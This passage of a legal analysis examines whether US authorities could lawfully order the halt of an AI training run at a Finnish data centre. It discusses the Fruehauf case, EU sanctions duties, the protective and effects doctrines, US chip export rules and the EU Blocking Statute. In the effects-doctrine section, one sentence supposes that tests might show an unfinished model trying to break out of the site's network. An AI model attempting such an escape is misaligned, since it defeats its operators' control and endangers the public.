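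The Detroit company appealed, but the Paris Court of Appeal upheld the decision on 22 May 1965. It reasoned that a judge deciding whether to appoint an administrator should put the company's interests before the personal interests of particular shareholders, even if those shareholders hold the majority. Bos described the ground for the decision as abuse of right, the doctrine that people may not misuse a power the law gives them. The French courts decided the case under company law and did not rule on whether the United States had jurisdiction to give its order.

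The US Treasury then accepted that Americans no longer controlled Fruehauf-France and took no action against the parent. Washington conceded nothing in principle, because its own rules made authority over a foreign company depend on American control, which the French court had removed. A US lawyer could reconcile the episode with the American theory that the government may give orders to a parent for as long as the parent has the power to carry them out.

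But the case also shows a weakness in that theory, because the Detroit company's power over Fruehauf-France came from French law, which gave the shareholders their votes and the directors their authority. A French judge could suspend that power when the majority used it against the company. An order to a parent likewise depends on powers that the host state's law creates and can limit. Finland can make this argument without proving any rule of international law about corporate nationality.

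*Fruehauf* is a weaker precedent for arrangement B, where the US firm owns all the shares. Fruehauf-France had French directors willing to sue and an outside customer with a valuable contract, and it faced a real prospect of collapse. A wholly owned subsidiary that trains models only for its parent may have none of these. An administrator at the data centre would also depend on the parent's engineers, and perhaps could not prevent the parent from shutting down the training run remotely.

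### The EU's "best efforts" duty

European governments have also regulated foreign companies through the people who direct them. Besides the British rules on profits, Bos cited a 1980 Dutch law on financial dealings with other countries. Under this law, the Dutch central bank could treat a foreign company that received instructions from Dutch territory as a resident. This was meant to stop people from evading the law through a dummy company abroad. Two years later, a Dutch court rejected a similar American claim in *Sensor*.

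A more recent example is Article 8a, which the EU added to its main regulation on sanctions against Russia in June 2024. It requires people and companies in the EU to "undertake their best efforts" to ensure that the foreign entities they own or control do not take part in activities that undermine the sanctions (quoted in Plesner's *Understanding Article 8a ('Best Efforts') and its impact on EU operators*).

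The European Commission, the EU's executive, has read this duty broadly. According to Mondaq's *Extraterritorial application of EU sanctions targeting Russia*, the Commission's guidance suggests that a parent may be in breach if its foreign subsidiary trades restricted goods in Russia, or if it does not stop the subsidiary from using its intellectual property to supply goods covered by EU export bans. Hughes Hubbard's *European Commission Releases FAQs on the “Best Effort” Obligation under EU Sanctions* (2024) reported that a parent can be liable if it knows that a subsidiary is undermining the sanctions and lets it continue.

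Suppose a Finnish company owns a subsidiary in a country that has no sanctions against Russia. The subsidiary's trade with Russia is lawful there, and the local government may want it to continue, but EU law requires the Finnish parent to try to stop it. If Finland objected to a halt order, it would be complaining about much the same kind of interference.

The EU has three replies:

- The duty requires effort and does not guarantee a result. Squire Patton Boggs' *Key updates on the best efforts obligation under Article 8a* describes it as a duty to take reasonable and proportionate action.
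- What the parent must do depends on how much effective control it has. The preamble to the 2024 amendment recognises that another country's law may prevent a parent from exercising control.
- The sanctions respond to Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a grave breach of international law, whereas a firm training a model in Finland may have broken no law at all.

The point about foreign law is the most useful to Finland, because it distinguishes the EU duty from an order that holds the parent responsible whatever happens. The argument from Russia's conduct is weaker. Washington could say that preventing a catastrophe is at least as important as responding to a war. And although the duty exists only in the Russia and Belarus sanctions, the Commission encourages companies to treat it as good practice globally, according to McCann FitzGerald's *EU Sanctions against Russia and Belarus*.

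Finland applies these sanctions itself, so it cannot credibly argue that every order to a parent about a foreign subsidiary is unlawful. It could argue that such an order must allow for the host state's law, as the EU's own duty does.

Washington could take advantage of this by copying the European wording. Congress used a similar method when it legislated against bribery of foreign officials. Lowenfeld noted that it required American parents to supervise their subsidiaries incorporated abroad and keep accurate records, rather than extending the prohibitions to the subsidiaries themselves. Finland would find it hard to challenge a halt order that required only best efforts. But it could defeat such an order more easily, since a parent that had tried to stop the run would owe no penalty if a Finnish court had put an administrator in charge.

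### What the subsidiary's directors may do

When the parent passes the order on to its Finnish subsidiary, the subsidiary's directors must decide whether they may follow it. Under Finnish company law, they owe the subsidiary a duty to act with care and promote its interests, and neither the parent nor the US government can release them from that duty.

In arrangement B this will seldom prevent a halt. Unless its articles of association provide otherwise, a Finnish company exists to make a profit for its shareholders, and here the US firm is the only one. Finnish law also lets shareholders make a particular decision that would normally belong to the board, if they are unanimous. As sole shareholder, the US firm could therefore decide to stop the run itself. The directors would have to carry out the decision unless it was contrary to Finnish law, and the firm could replace any who refused.

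The directors' position would change if halting training threatened the subsidiary's survival. It might owe large sums for electricity, equipment and loans while earning nothing from its idle machines. Careful directors would ask the parent to keep paying for the computing or to promise in writing to cover the losses. If the parent agreed, the argument that succeeded in *Fruehauf* would be much weaker. If it refused, the directors would have a good reason to delay, and creditors might have claims against directors who had simply followed instructions.

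Arrangement C gives the US firm much less power, but the US government might still treat the firm as a parent and order it to stop the joint venture. The Institute's 1995 resolution would support this if the firm ran the site, because the resolution defines control as the power to exercise "decisive influence", which a minority owner can have through management contracts or licences.

The directors whom the US firm had nominated would still owe their duties to the joint venture. If they voted to stop a profitable and lawful run only because the US government wanted it stopped, they could be liable to the joint venture for its losses. If they were Americans and voted to continue, they might face penalties at home, as the American directors of Fruehauf-France did. They could abstain or resign, but the Finnish majority could then keep the run going.

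The US firm has more freedom as a shareholder, since shareholders may generally vote in their own interest. It could, for instance, use a veto under the shareholders' agreement to block the next budget, although it might owe damages if it had promised to support the project. A carefully drafted order would therefore require the US firm to use its own rights without requiring it to direct its nominees' votes.

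A joint venture with an American majority and a Finnish minority would be closer to *Fruehauf* than arrangement C is. The US firm could outvote the Finnish investors, but the investors could ask a Finnish court to protect the company or their own rights. The American rules of 1968 on foreign subsidiaries' profits raised a similar problem. According to *A European Legal Point of View*, a witness told Congress that the rules did not exempt companies that could not comply because local law protected minority shareholders. If a halt order also lacked such an exemption, the US could penalize the firm for continuing a training run that a Finnish court had forbidden it to stop.

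## Security threats, effects and US-made chips as grounds for jurisdiction

An order to a parent company achieves little where the US firm holds only a minority stake, and the Finnish operator in arrangement D has no American parent. Washington needs a link to the United States other than ownership to give orders to those companies. It could argue that the model threatens US security, that the harm would occur on US territory, or that the site runs on American technology.

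### The protective principle

Under the protective principle, a state may regulate certain conduct abroad that threatens its security or governmental functions, even if the person responsible is a foreigner. Voetelink (2023), in *The Extraterritorial Reach of US Export Control Law*, lists espionage, counterfeiting the state's currency and conspiring abroad to evade its immigration laws as typical cases. Such acts often do no harm in the country where they occur, so that country may have no law against them, and perhaps no state would prohibit them if the threatened state could not.

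In 1982 the European Communities wrote that the protective principle was not generally accepted. They also used a narrow American definition, which covered only acts "generally recognized as crimes by States with reasonably developed legal systems". Lawyers now accept the principle more readily, but they have never settled which interests are vital enough to justify jurisdiction. Voetelink warns that a state could abuse the principle by defining its security too broadly.

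Training an AI model does not much resemble the accepted cases. It is lawful in Finland, so the 1982 definition would exclude it. Spies and counterfeiters deliberately act against the state, whereas an AI firm is trying to make a product. The usual rationale is also weaker, because a model that could help someone start an epidemic would endanger Finns as well as Americans, so Finland would have its own reasons to stop it. Washington could reply that the principle covers threats regardless of motive, and that criminal law always lags behind new dangers. This reply is reasonable if the danger is grave and the host state is doing nothing about it.

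### The effects doctrine

The effects doctrine is the claim that a state may regulate conduct abroad that has direct, foreseeable and substantial effects on its territory. It grew out of an older, less controversial rule that a state may prosecute an offence that begins abroad and ends on its territory, such as a shot fired across a border.

American judges extended the idea in competition law. In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, a US appeals court held that American law could apply to foreign producers who agreed abroad to restrict the supply of aluminium, if they meant to affect US imports and did. The EU's Court of First Instance accepted a similar argument in *Gencor* (1999), when it upheld European control over a merger of South African platinum businesses because the merger would foreseeably have an immediate and substantial effect in Europe. The Court of Justice endorsed a comparable test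 in *Intel* in 2017. As an EU member, Finland would therefore find it hard to reject the doctrine outright.

The host state can insist on the limits of effects-based jurisdiction, though. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* (Dodge, 2023) discusses the American prosecution of Meng Wanzhou, an executive of the Chinese company Huawei. Prosecutors accused her of misleading the British bank HSBC at a meeting in Hong Kong, apparently on the theory that this led the bank's US subsidiary to clear dollar payments in breach of sanctions on Iran. Dodge, an American law professor, told the Canadian court hearing her extradition case that the prosecution violated international law. He doubted that her statements had caused the payments or, if they had, that the effect was substantial.

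Causation would be a problem for a halt order too. A training run by itself does almost nothing in the United States. Harm would usually follow only if the firm finished the model, somebody released or stole it, and somebody else used it against Americans, and each step makes the effect less direct. The US government could argue that it must act before copies of a model circulate, because nobody can recall them afterwards. The causal chain would be shorter if tests showed that the unfinished model was trying to break out of the site's network.

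### The European replies of 1982

The European Communities dismissed both the security and effects grounds in one paragraph of their comments. They pointed out that Washington had not invoked national security, since the Commerce Department had issued the pipeline regulations under section 6 of the Export Administration Act, which covered foreign policy, rather than section 5, which covered national security. They also thought nobody could seriously argue that European exports to Siberia had direct, foreseeable and substantial effects in the United States, let alone effects that formed part of a crime or tort (a civil wrong) under American law.

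The reply about security would not help Finland, because a president ordering a halt would certainly cite national security. The United States has given it as at least part of the reason each time it has extended its controls on foreign-made products in recent years, and Voetelink suggests that it may have learned this from the pipeline dispute. Finland would have to argue that the threat was not real or not serious enough, which would be harder than showing that the order relied on the wrong section of a statute.

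The reply about effects depended on the fact that pipeline equipment was harmless to Americans. If a stranger could use a model to learn how to grow a lethal virus, that virus might kill people in Texas as easily as in Helsinki. Mass killing is a crime in every legal system, so the requirement of a crime or tort would not protect the site either.

### A dangerous model, a rival model and a disputed one

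Suppose that halfway through a run in arrangement B, tests show that the model can guide untrained people through most of the steps of making a biological weapon. Suppose also that the site's security is too weak to stop a capable thief from stealing the weights, so a ban on release would not be enough. The United States would have a strong claim to jurisdiction on both security and effects grounds, because the threat is to a vital interest and the harm is foreseeable and enormous. The claim would not cancel Finland's authority over its own territory, but it would support an order to the Finnish subsidiary, whatever the subsidiary's nationality.

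Suppose the joint venture in arrangement C is about to finish a model that is better than anything in the United States, and both governments are satisfied with its safeguards. American firms would lose customers to a better product, whereas *Alcoa* and *Gencor* concerned agreements and mergers that could distort a market. Washington might instead adapt its argument that losing the lead in AI to China would harm US security because China would use the technology for weapons and military planning. Voetelink finds even this argument "a far cry" from espionage and counterfeiting, although he thinks AI may be dangerous enough to justify it. The argument is much weaker against Finland, a NATO ally. If falling behind an ally counted as a security threat, the United States could regulate almost any successful technology company in the world.

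The hardest case is a real disagreement about risk between competent assessors who have seen the same tests. Suppose US assessors put the chance that the finished model will enable a mass-casualty attack at 5 per cent, and Finnish assessors put it below 0.1 per cent. A government surely does not have to wait for certainty before acting against a catastrophe, and a 5 per cent chance of one is frightening. But if one government's contested estimate were enough to make an effect "foreseeable", the foreseeability requirement would hardly limit jurisdiction.

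Which team is more likely to be right depends on what they disagree about. The American team probably knows more about how easily an attacker in the United States could obtain the necessary materials, while the Finnish team may know more about whether thieves could get into the site. Much of the disagreement could also come from different guesses about how much the model will improve by the end of training, which neither government is better placed to judge.

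### Who judges the danger

No international body has the authority to settle such a dispute immediately, so each government first judges for itself. A court or arbitrator might review the decision months later, if one has jurisdiction. If the reviewer accepted whatever the United States called a security threat, the protective principle would have no limits, but requiring proof that the attack would have happened would prevent any state from acting in time.

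Voetelink takes the sensible middle position that a state should explain why it needs to regulate abroad, especially when the activity is unlike the accepted cases. He finds some of the reasons the United States has given for its export controls too general. For a halt order, a convincing explanation would include test results that Finnish experts could reproduce, an account of how this particular model could lead to deaths in the United States, and the reasons for not simply banning its release.

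Some of the evidence might be secret or useful to terrorists, but the United States could still show it to a few Finnish officials with security clearances, as allies often do with intelligence. If it refused, Finland would have good reason to treat the danger as unproven.

### How US rules follow a chip

Jurisdiction based on the chips' American origin rests on a different kind of argument, because it requires no prediction about the model. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs most US export controls, claims authority over many goods after they leave the United States and over some that were never in the country.

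The oldest claim concerns re-export. If a Finnish company buys a controlled American server, it may need a US licence to send it to a third country or transfer it to another user in Finland. A second set of rules usually applies to foreign-made goods when controlled US content exceeds 10 or 25 per cent of the product, depending on the destination.

The foreign direct product rule reaches further. It covers certain foreign-made goods, even those with no American parts, if their makers used specified US technology, software or equipment. Dodge explains that this matters for AI because almost all chip manufacturing uses some American technology, even though factories in Taiwan, South Korea and Japan make the most advanced chips, on machines from the Netherlands. A chip can therefore travel from Taiwan to Finland without entering the United States and still be subject to US regulations.

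The United States introduced the first such rule in 1959 and kept it fairly narrow for sixty years. BIS aimed a new version at Huawei in 2020. In 2022 it applied others to all of Russia and Belarus, and that October it added rules to restrict China's access to advanced chips and supercomputers. *Out of Control* (Teter 2026) criticises this expansion.

### The rule of November 2026

Until recently these controls had a large gap. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power remotely, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent time on one elsewhere. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) gives the example of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that has provided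 computing power to Chinese customers from data centres in South-East Asia.

An interim final rule, which an agency puts into force before considering public comments, took effect on 19 November 2026 and narrows the gap. BIS (2026) said the rule was meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions on US technology.

The main provision requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows they will go into a data centre serving certain customers. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that these are companies headquartered, or with an ultimate parent headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The provision applies only if the data centre provides them with more than 12 million units of "total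 processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. About 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips provide that much, far fewer than a frontier training run needs.

Under the rule, the operator of a data centre in Finland has to find out who ultimately owns its customers. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the text as requiring "robust due diligence", including on indirect ownership. The operator may also have to add up the computing it provides at several sites if they work together as one. A change of use after delivery can require a new licence, even for an owner who took no part in the original purchase. A data centre that was already serving such customers above the threshold must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

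None of this would stop an American firm from training a model in Finland, because the rule depends on who the customer is and not on how dangerous the model may be. But a chip-based halt order could work in a similar way. If BIS required US safety approval for every large training run instead of testing for Chinese ownership, the rule would apply even to the Finnish operator in arrangement D.

### Can a chip carry jurisdiction with it?

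In 1982 the European Communities answered that "goods and technology do not have any nationality". They noted that many of the patents on the pipeline technology were registered in Europe. They also cited two decisions, from Hong Kong in 1953 and Antwerp in 1966, as confirming that American goods do not remain under US jurisdiction once they have been unloaded in another country. Two decisions are weak support for a general rule of international law, but the reasoning is sound, since a person in Finland who buys an American car does not have to follow American traffic law when driving it there.

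Later writers mostly agree that nationality cannot justify these rules but disagree about whether anything else can. Voetelink argues that security can, because a state may try to keep an adversary from obtaining weapons or sensitive equipment made with the state's own technology. Dodge finds that none of the traditional grounds, including security, fits the foreign direct product rules, and he is not sure that the origin of technology amounts to a genuine connection.

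Dodge also sees a difficulty for his own view, because unlike the European governments of 1982, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands did not protest against the chip controls on China. Voetelink cautions that people can easily mistake this silence for acceptance. These governments had their own reasons to go along with limits on China's access to advanced chips. They might react differently to a rule that shut down a data centre in their own country.

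Whether Dodge or Voetelink is right, the chips' US origin would not be enough to justify a halt order. If Dodge is right, it gives Washington no authority over the Finnish operator. If Voetelink is right, the authority comes from the security threat, so Washington would have to show that this model, at this site, was a danger to the United States. It could not simply reuse its reasons for keeping chips away from the Chinese military.

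### Access on American terms

A better US argument than the origin of the goods is that nobody has a right to buy American technology, so Washington may set conditions on selling it. Dodge quotes the legal scholars Tom Ruys and Cedric Ryngaert that most American measures of this sort "merely amount to the denial of privileges". For the same reason, Dodge accepts the Entity List, a register of foreign organisations that cannot receive controlled US goods without a licence. The list restricts exports from US territory, over which the United States plainly has jurisdiction.

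On this view, BIS could refuse the Finnish operator any more American chips unless it agrees to stop a training run when the US government asks. That would be hard to challenge on jurisdictional grounds. American licences already carry many conditions, and BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) provides for customer checks and lists of remote users in some sales.

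The argument is weaker for chips that a Taiwanese factory ships straight to Finland than for goods that leave the United States, because Washington then has to control a sale between two foreign companies. It also justifies refusing future sales better than it justifies fining or imprisoning people for what they did abroad with an earlier purchase. The European Communities objected in 1982 that a government misuses freedom of contract if it systematically encourages companies to accept its authority in private agreements. A Finnish operator's consent might not be very free, since there are so few alternatives to American technology for frontier training.

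The United States has sometimes relaxed its rules for partners. Voetelink describes an exemption from the Russia controls for countries that adopted substantially similar controls. A chip-based safety rule could likewise exempt sites in countries that have their own power to stop dangerous training. Finland would then decide whether to halt training at its own site, although Washington would still decide whether Finland's law was good enough.

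### Chips already in the building

A halt order would concern chips that are already installed and running. In May 2026, BIS clarified that exporters still needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese-owned companies outside China. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) added that, "until further notice", it did not require "bona fide operators of data centers" to stop using, storing or servicing such chips that had already been delivered.

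According to Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, this covers data centres that may have received chips without a valid licence. Holland & Knight (2026) observed that the guidance does not define a bona fide operator, so the concession is less secure than it sounds. The words "until further notice" also suggest that BIS believes it could order operators to stop.

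The United States has some basis for claiming jurisdiction through the chips if somebody broke its rules to deliver them. US regulations forbid people to use or service a controlled item if they know that its export was unlawful, so an order to stop would follow from the original breach. The United States has a separate argument if the buyer accepted a licence that expressly allowed it to halt training. But if the chips arrived lawfully and without any such condition, an order to switch them off would be a new rule about Finnish property in Finland. The United States could have refused the sale two years earlier, but that does not mean it kept a right to decide how the buyer uses the chips.

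In arrangement D, Washington doesn't need to claim jurisdiction over the US-made chips to stop the American customer. It would need to do so if the customer obeyed and the Finnish operator then offered the machines to a Finnish laboratory that wanted to train a similar model. US export rules treat a change of end use or end user within a foreign country as a transfer, so BIS could say that the operator needed a licence before the laboratory started work. This rule is much less useful against the original run, because an operator that continues the same job for the same customer has changed neither the end use nor the end user.

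Even the case about the new customer is uncertain. The laboratory would send instructions to the machines but never possess them, and the November rule changes the old position on remote access only for customers tied to embargoed countries. BIS could amend the rule to cover everyone, which might be enough under US law, and Teter thinks legal challenges to the foreign direct product rule are unlikely to succeed. Under international law, however, the operator would still be a Finnish company using its own property in Finland, and Washington would have to justify the order by the danger of the model.

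A government that used chips this way would also harm its own interests later. *Out of Control* warns that the expanding rule could make other countries retaliate or hesitate to rely on American products. If operators learned that Washington might switch off machines they had already bought, they would have a strong reason to buy the next ones elsewhere, even if those were slower.

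## Laws that forbid companies to obey foreign orders

Even if Finland has a good legal objection to a US halt order, the training run could still stop because the people at the site may obey the order anyway. They may fear American penalties, and Finnish law doesn't ordinarily punish a company for switching off its own machines. A blocking law forbids persons in a state to obey specified foreign laws or orders, so a company that complies with such an order risks a penalty in that state.

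### Britain's Act of 1980

The UK's *Protection of Trading Interests Act 1980* lets a minister act against a foreign measure if the minister finds that it regulates international trade, applies to things that businesses in Britain do outside the foreign state's territory, and damages or threatens British trading interests. The minister makes an order bringing the measure under the Act, and can then require businesses to report foreign demands and direct them not to comply, as the government did for John Brown in 1982.

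Knowingly disobeying a direction is a crime punishable by a fine, but not by prison. The Act also bars British courts from enforcing foreign judgments for multiple damages, such as the triple damages available in American competition cases. A British company that has already paid such a judgment can generally sue in Britain to recover the part that exceeded compensation.

The Act covers measures that a foreign government has only proposed, so a minister could prepare before a halt order arrived. It applies to anyone who carries on business in Britain, including a foreign company with a branch there. But a foreign company commits no offence by what it does outside the United Kingdom, so a Delaware firm with a branch in Wales could lawfully stop its training run from California. The minister would have to show that a safety order regulates international trade. The minister probably could, since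 the Act defines trade as any business activity, and a British subsidiary that sells computing to its Californian parent is trading across a border.

### The EU Blocking Statute

The EU law is *Council Regulation (EC) No 2271/96* (1996), usually called the Blocking Statute. The EU adopted it in response to American sanctions on Cuba, Iran and Libya. It applies in Finland without a Finnish act of parliament.

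Under Article 1, the statute counteracts the foreign laws listed in its annex. All of them are American, and they now concern only Cuba and Iran. One is the 2012 Iran law, which the annex describes as applying to "foreign subsidiaries owned or controlled by US persons". *The Increasing Extraterritoriality of EU Sanctions Law* (Göcke 2026, Heidelberg Journal of International Law) explains that US sanctions, except those on Cuba and Iran, do not generally bind the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The EU has therefore already blocked the two sanctions programmes in which the US makes the kind of claim it would make in arrangement B.

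If a listed law affects a person's economic or financial interests, Article 2 requires that person to inform the European Commission within 30 days. In a company, this duty falls on the directors and managers. Article 3 protects the confidentiality of the information reported.

Under Article 4, foreign judgments and administrative decisions that apply a listed law have no effect in the EU. If the US law behind a halt order were on the list, an American agency could not collect a fine from the subsidiary's assets in Finland, but it could still collect from the parent in California.

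The main prohibition, in Article 5, bars anyone covered by the statute from complying, "actively or by deliberate omission", with a requirement that results directly or indirectly from a listed law. The Commission can grant an exemption if disobedience would seriously damage the company's interests or those of the EU. A committee of member-state representatives reviews the draft decision. In a dispute over AI safety, the Commission might let a Finnish company obey a US order to protect the EU's own interests, if the Commission shared the US government's fears about the model.

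Under Article 6, a covered person who suffers losses because a listed law was applied can recover them, including legal costs, from whoever caused them. Courts can order the sale of that party's assets in the EU, including its shares in EU companies. If the US partner in arrangement C abandoned the training run because of US orders, the joint venture could try to recover its losses, perhaps from the sale of the partner's shares in the venture. The partner would reply that the US government had caused the loss, and a foreign state normally has immunity for such acts.

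Article 9 lets each member state set its own penalties but requires them to be "effective, proportional and dissuasive". Germany's maximum fine for breaching the ban is €500,000, which is trivial compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

### Who must disobey

Article 11 covers every legal person incorporated in the EU, whoever owns it. Under this incorporation test, the statute applies to the subsidiary in B, the joint venture in C and the operator in D. It also covers some shipping companies formed elsewhere, if EU nationals control them and their ships are registered in a member state.

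A branch of a US company is not a legal person incorporated in the EU, so the statute does not bind the company in arrangement A. The Commission's 2018 guidance draws the same distinction between subsidiaries and branches. But Article 11 also covers individuals, including EU nationals who live in the EU and anyone else there "acting in a professional capacity". On a literal reading, a Finnish site manager who shut down the branch's machines because of a listed law would be in breach, even though the employer was free to obey it. An American director would also be bound while attending a board meeting in Helsinki, but not when voting by video from California. No court appears to have ruled on such a case.

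The table assumes that the EU has listed the US law behind the halt order.

| Arrangement | Bound by the Blocking Statute | Free to obey Washington |
|---|---|---|
| A. Branch | Staff working in Finland | The US firm |
| B. Wholly owned subsidiary | The Finnish company, and its directors and staff in the EU | The US parent |
| C. Joint venture | The joint venture and its Finnish investors | The US shareholder |
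| D. Rented computing | The Finnish operator | The US customer |

The statute would make the biggest difference in B. Once the EU had listed the US law, a shareholder decision to stop the run because of that law would be unlawful in Finland, so the subsidiary's directors could refuse to carry it out. Replacing the directors would not change this, because their successors would represent the same Finnish company. The US government also could not avoid the ban just by addressing its order to the parent, because an instruction the parent passed on would result indirectly from the listed law.

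### Bank Melli and Telekom Deutschland

The Court of Justice first interpreted the EU Blocking Statute in December 2021, 25 years after its adoption, according to Steptoe's *First Court of Justice judgment to interpret EU Blocking Statute*. Telekom Deutschland, a Deutsche Telekom company, supplied phone and internet services to the German branch of Bank Melli, which the Iranian state owns. In 2018, as the United States restored its sanctions on Iran, Telekom ended the contracts early without giving a reason. The bank sued in Hamburg, arguing that Telekom was obeying a law on the EU's list. Deutsche Telekom had a lot to lose by defying the US sanctions, because it made about half its turnover in the United States, according to Reuters' *EU firms can scrap Iran deals if U.S. sanctions' costs too high* (2021).

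According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The prohibition imposed by EU law on complying with secondary sanctions* (2021), the judges held that the bank could rely on the ban in a civil suit, and that the ban applied even though no American authority had specifically ordered Telekom to act. A company may still end a contract without giving a reason. But if the evidence suggests at first sight that it did so to comply with a listed law, the company must prove that it had another reason.

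If it cannot, a court may annul the termination, unless that would cause the company disproportionate economic loss. This limit comes from the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects the freedom to conduct a business. The national court must weigh the likely loss against the aims of the statute, and may count a failure to apply for an exemption against the company. The judges sent the case back to Hamburg for the court there to decide this.

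The judges were less strict with companies than their adviser had been. In *Opinion of Advocate General Hogan*, Hogan (2021) thought that a company should have to give its reasons for ending such a contract, and that a national court should order it to continue the contract if those reasons were inadequate. He accepted that a consistent ethical policy could be an adequate reason.

Under the rule on proof, a Finnish subsidiary that stopped training the day after a halt order would have to show why it stopped. Its best evidence might be a safety policy, published before the order, that required a pause after a particular test result. An explanation written the following week would be much less convincing.

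The proportionality limit would help the company more. A frontier AI firm usually has its head office, most of its engineers and a large share of its customers in the United States, so it is even more exposed there than Deutsche Telekom. A Finnish court might therefore let the subsidiary obey the US order. However, the limit concerns losses to the company covered by the ban. If the subsidiary did no business in the United States, Finland could argue that most of the loss would fall on the parent, which the statute leaves free to obey. The judgment does not clearly settle how much the parent's losses count.

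### A record of little enforcement

The statute has been in force for thirty years, but there are few known enforcement cases. *Defending Justice* (2025), a brief by the Palestinian human rights organisation Al-Haq, says that implementation has been limited and that member states take different approaches.

In one of the better-known cases, the Austrian bank BAWAG closed the accounts of about a hundred Cuban customers in 2007, ahead of its takeover by the US investment firm Cerberus. The Austrian government opened proceedings under the statute, but dropped the case after BAWAG obtained permission from Washington to serve the Cubans. In 1997, Walmart's Canadian subsidiary took Cuban-made pyjamas off its shelves. Canada has its own law against obeying the Cuban embargo, and the subsidiary put the pyjamas back on sale after the government began to investigate. The threat of prosecution worked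 in both cases, but the American interest at stake was small. Washington would be far less likely to give way over a model that it considered a danger to the public.

The Commission has also used its power to excuse companies. In 2020 it allowed Clearstream, a German securities depository, to comply with US sanctions against IFIC, a German company that the Iranian state indirectly owned. IFIC challenged the exemption, but the EU's General Court ruled against it in 2023 and accepted that the Commission did not have to weigh IFIC's interests. So if the Commission exempted an AI subsidiary, a Finnish customer might have no say in the decision.

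Banks show why companies rarely defy US sanctions. The Atlantic Council points out that ING, Rabobank and ABN AMRO are deeply integrated into the American financial system, and that their US operations remain subject to US law whatever the EU does. James Patrick Sexton, a sanctions researcher quoted in the Asser Institute's *[Explainer] US sanctions against the ICC* (2026), says most EU companies would rather pay a European fine than risk losing access to that system.

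### The International Criminal Court in 2026

The EU is now deciding whether to use the statute again, this time over US sanctions on the International Criminal Court in The Hague, which tries individuals for war crimes, genocide and other grave offences. In February 2025 President Trump used emergency economic powers to authorise sanctions against people connected with the Court, in Executive Order 14203, the White House's *Imposing Sanctions on the International Criminal Court* (2025). On 9 October 2026 the United States sanctioned the Court itself. Americans must now freeze any of the Court's property that they hold, subject to licences and exceptions, according to *October 9, 2026* (2026), a post on Mr. Sanctions, a blog about US sanctions.

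The Court depends on American suppliers much as a foreign training site does. Sexton cites an official's estimate that over 90 per cent of the Court's work relied directly or indirectly on US companies at the beginning of 2025. Mr. Sanctions records that Washington issued four general licences on the day of the listing, including one for telecommunications and enterprise software. One of the exemptions expires on 7 April 2027.

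Spain's prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, had already called in May for Executive Order 14203 to be added to the annex, according to TRT World Research Centre's *A Shield with Gaps*. After the October listing, the chairs of five European Parliament bodies made the same demand, according to The Brussels Times' *European Parliament condemns US sanctions on International Criminal Court* (2026). The Coalition for the ICC, a network of over 2,500 civil society organisations, followed with its *Open Letter to the European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen* (2026). Reboul (2026), in *The Clock Is Ticking*, urged the Commission to act before the American licence expires.

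The Commission has not committed itself to activating the blocking statute. On the day of the listing, it said it was ready to take "any necessary measures" to let the Court work, according to AFP's *EU slams US sanctions on ICC, vows to help court keep working* (2026). Five days later, a spokesperson said the EU was not yet ready to activate the statute. In November, the EU's foreign policy chief, Kaja Kallas, called it a last resort, according to EconoTimes' *EU Seeks to Keep ICC Operating* (2026). On 4 December, Anadolu Ajansı's *AB'nin UCM'yi ABD yaptırımlarından koruyacak "Engelleme Tüzüğü"ne ilişkin belirsizlik sürüyor* reported that the justice commissioner, Michael McGrath, had again given no clear answer. He said there was still room for diplomacy and mentioned a recent notice on keeping EU companies' services to the Court running.

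Supporters of activation have a reasonable answer to the usual doubts about enforcement. Duval (2026), in *Europe Already Has a Weapon to Shield the ICC From Trump*, argues that firms supplying the Court with catering or electricity have much less to lose in the United States than banks that traded with Iran. The same would be true of a Finnish data centre's local electricity supplier or cooling contractor, but less so of its operator, which needs American chips.

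The delay is partly a choice, since the long wind-down gives diplomats time. The Commission might move faster if a halt order took effect at once. But it has hesitated for eight weeks over protecting an international court that it openly supports and that sits on EU territory. It would probably hesitate at least as long over an American company's training run, especially if some member states thought the US government might be right about the danger.

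### Putting a halt order on the list

The annex contains nothing on AI, so the statute would not apply to a halt order today. The Commission can add only "laws, regulations or other legislative instruments" to the annex, and an order to a single company hardly counts as one. The Commission would therefore have to list the instrument that authorised the order. Article 5 would then cover the order as a requirement resulting from a listed law.

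If Congress passed an act like the one Amodei proposes, the Commission could list the sections that apply to foreign sites. If the president relied on emergency powers, the Commission would do better to list the specific executive order, as Al-Haq proposes for the sanctions on the Court, because listing the emergency powers statute itself would also forbid Europeans to comply with many American sanctions that the EU supports. For the same reason, if the order rested on the chip rules, the Commission would have to list only the safety provision.

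The Commission adds a law to the list by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects within two months. Either can extend that period by four months, or both can shorten it by saying early that they will not object. In 2018 the Commission adopted the new Iran list on 6 June, and it took effect on 7 August. A training run may last only weeks, so a listing that began after the halt order would often come too late to keep the machines running.

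The listing might still matter if it took effect after training had stopped, because engineers regularly save copies of a partly trained model and can usually resume a run from the last one. A subsidiary that kept its machines idle after the listing because of the American order would be complying with that order by deliberate omission.

The Commission could instead list a new US act before anyone used it. But its power to list covers instruments "causing adverse effects", which suggests that some harm must already exist. The Commission could answer that the threat of an order was already deterring investment in European sites. A British minister would not need that argument, because the 1980 Act also covers threatened damage.

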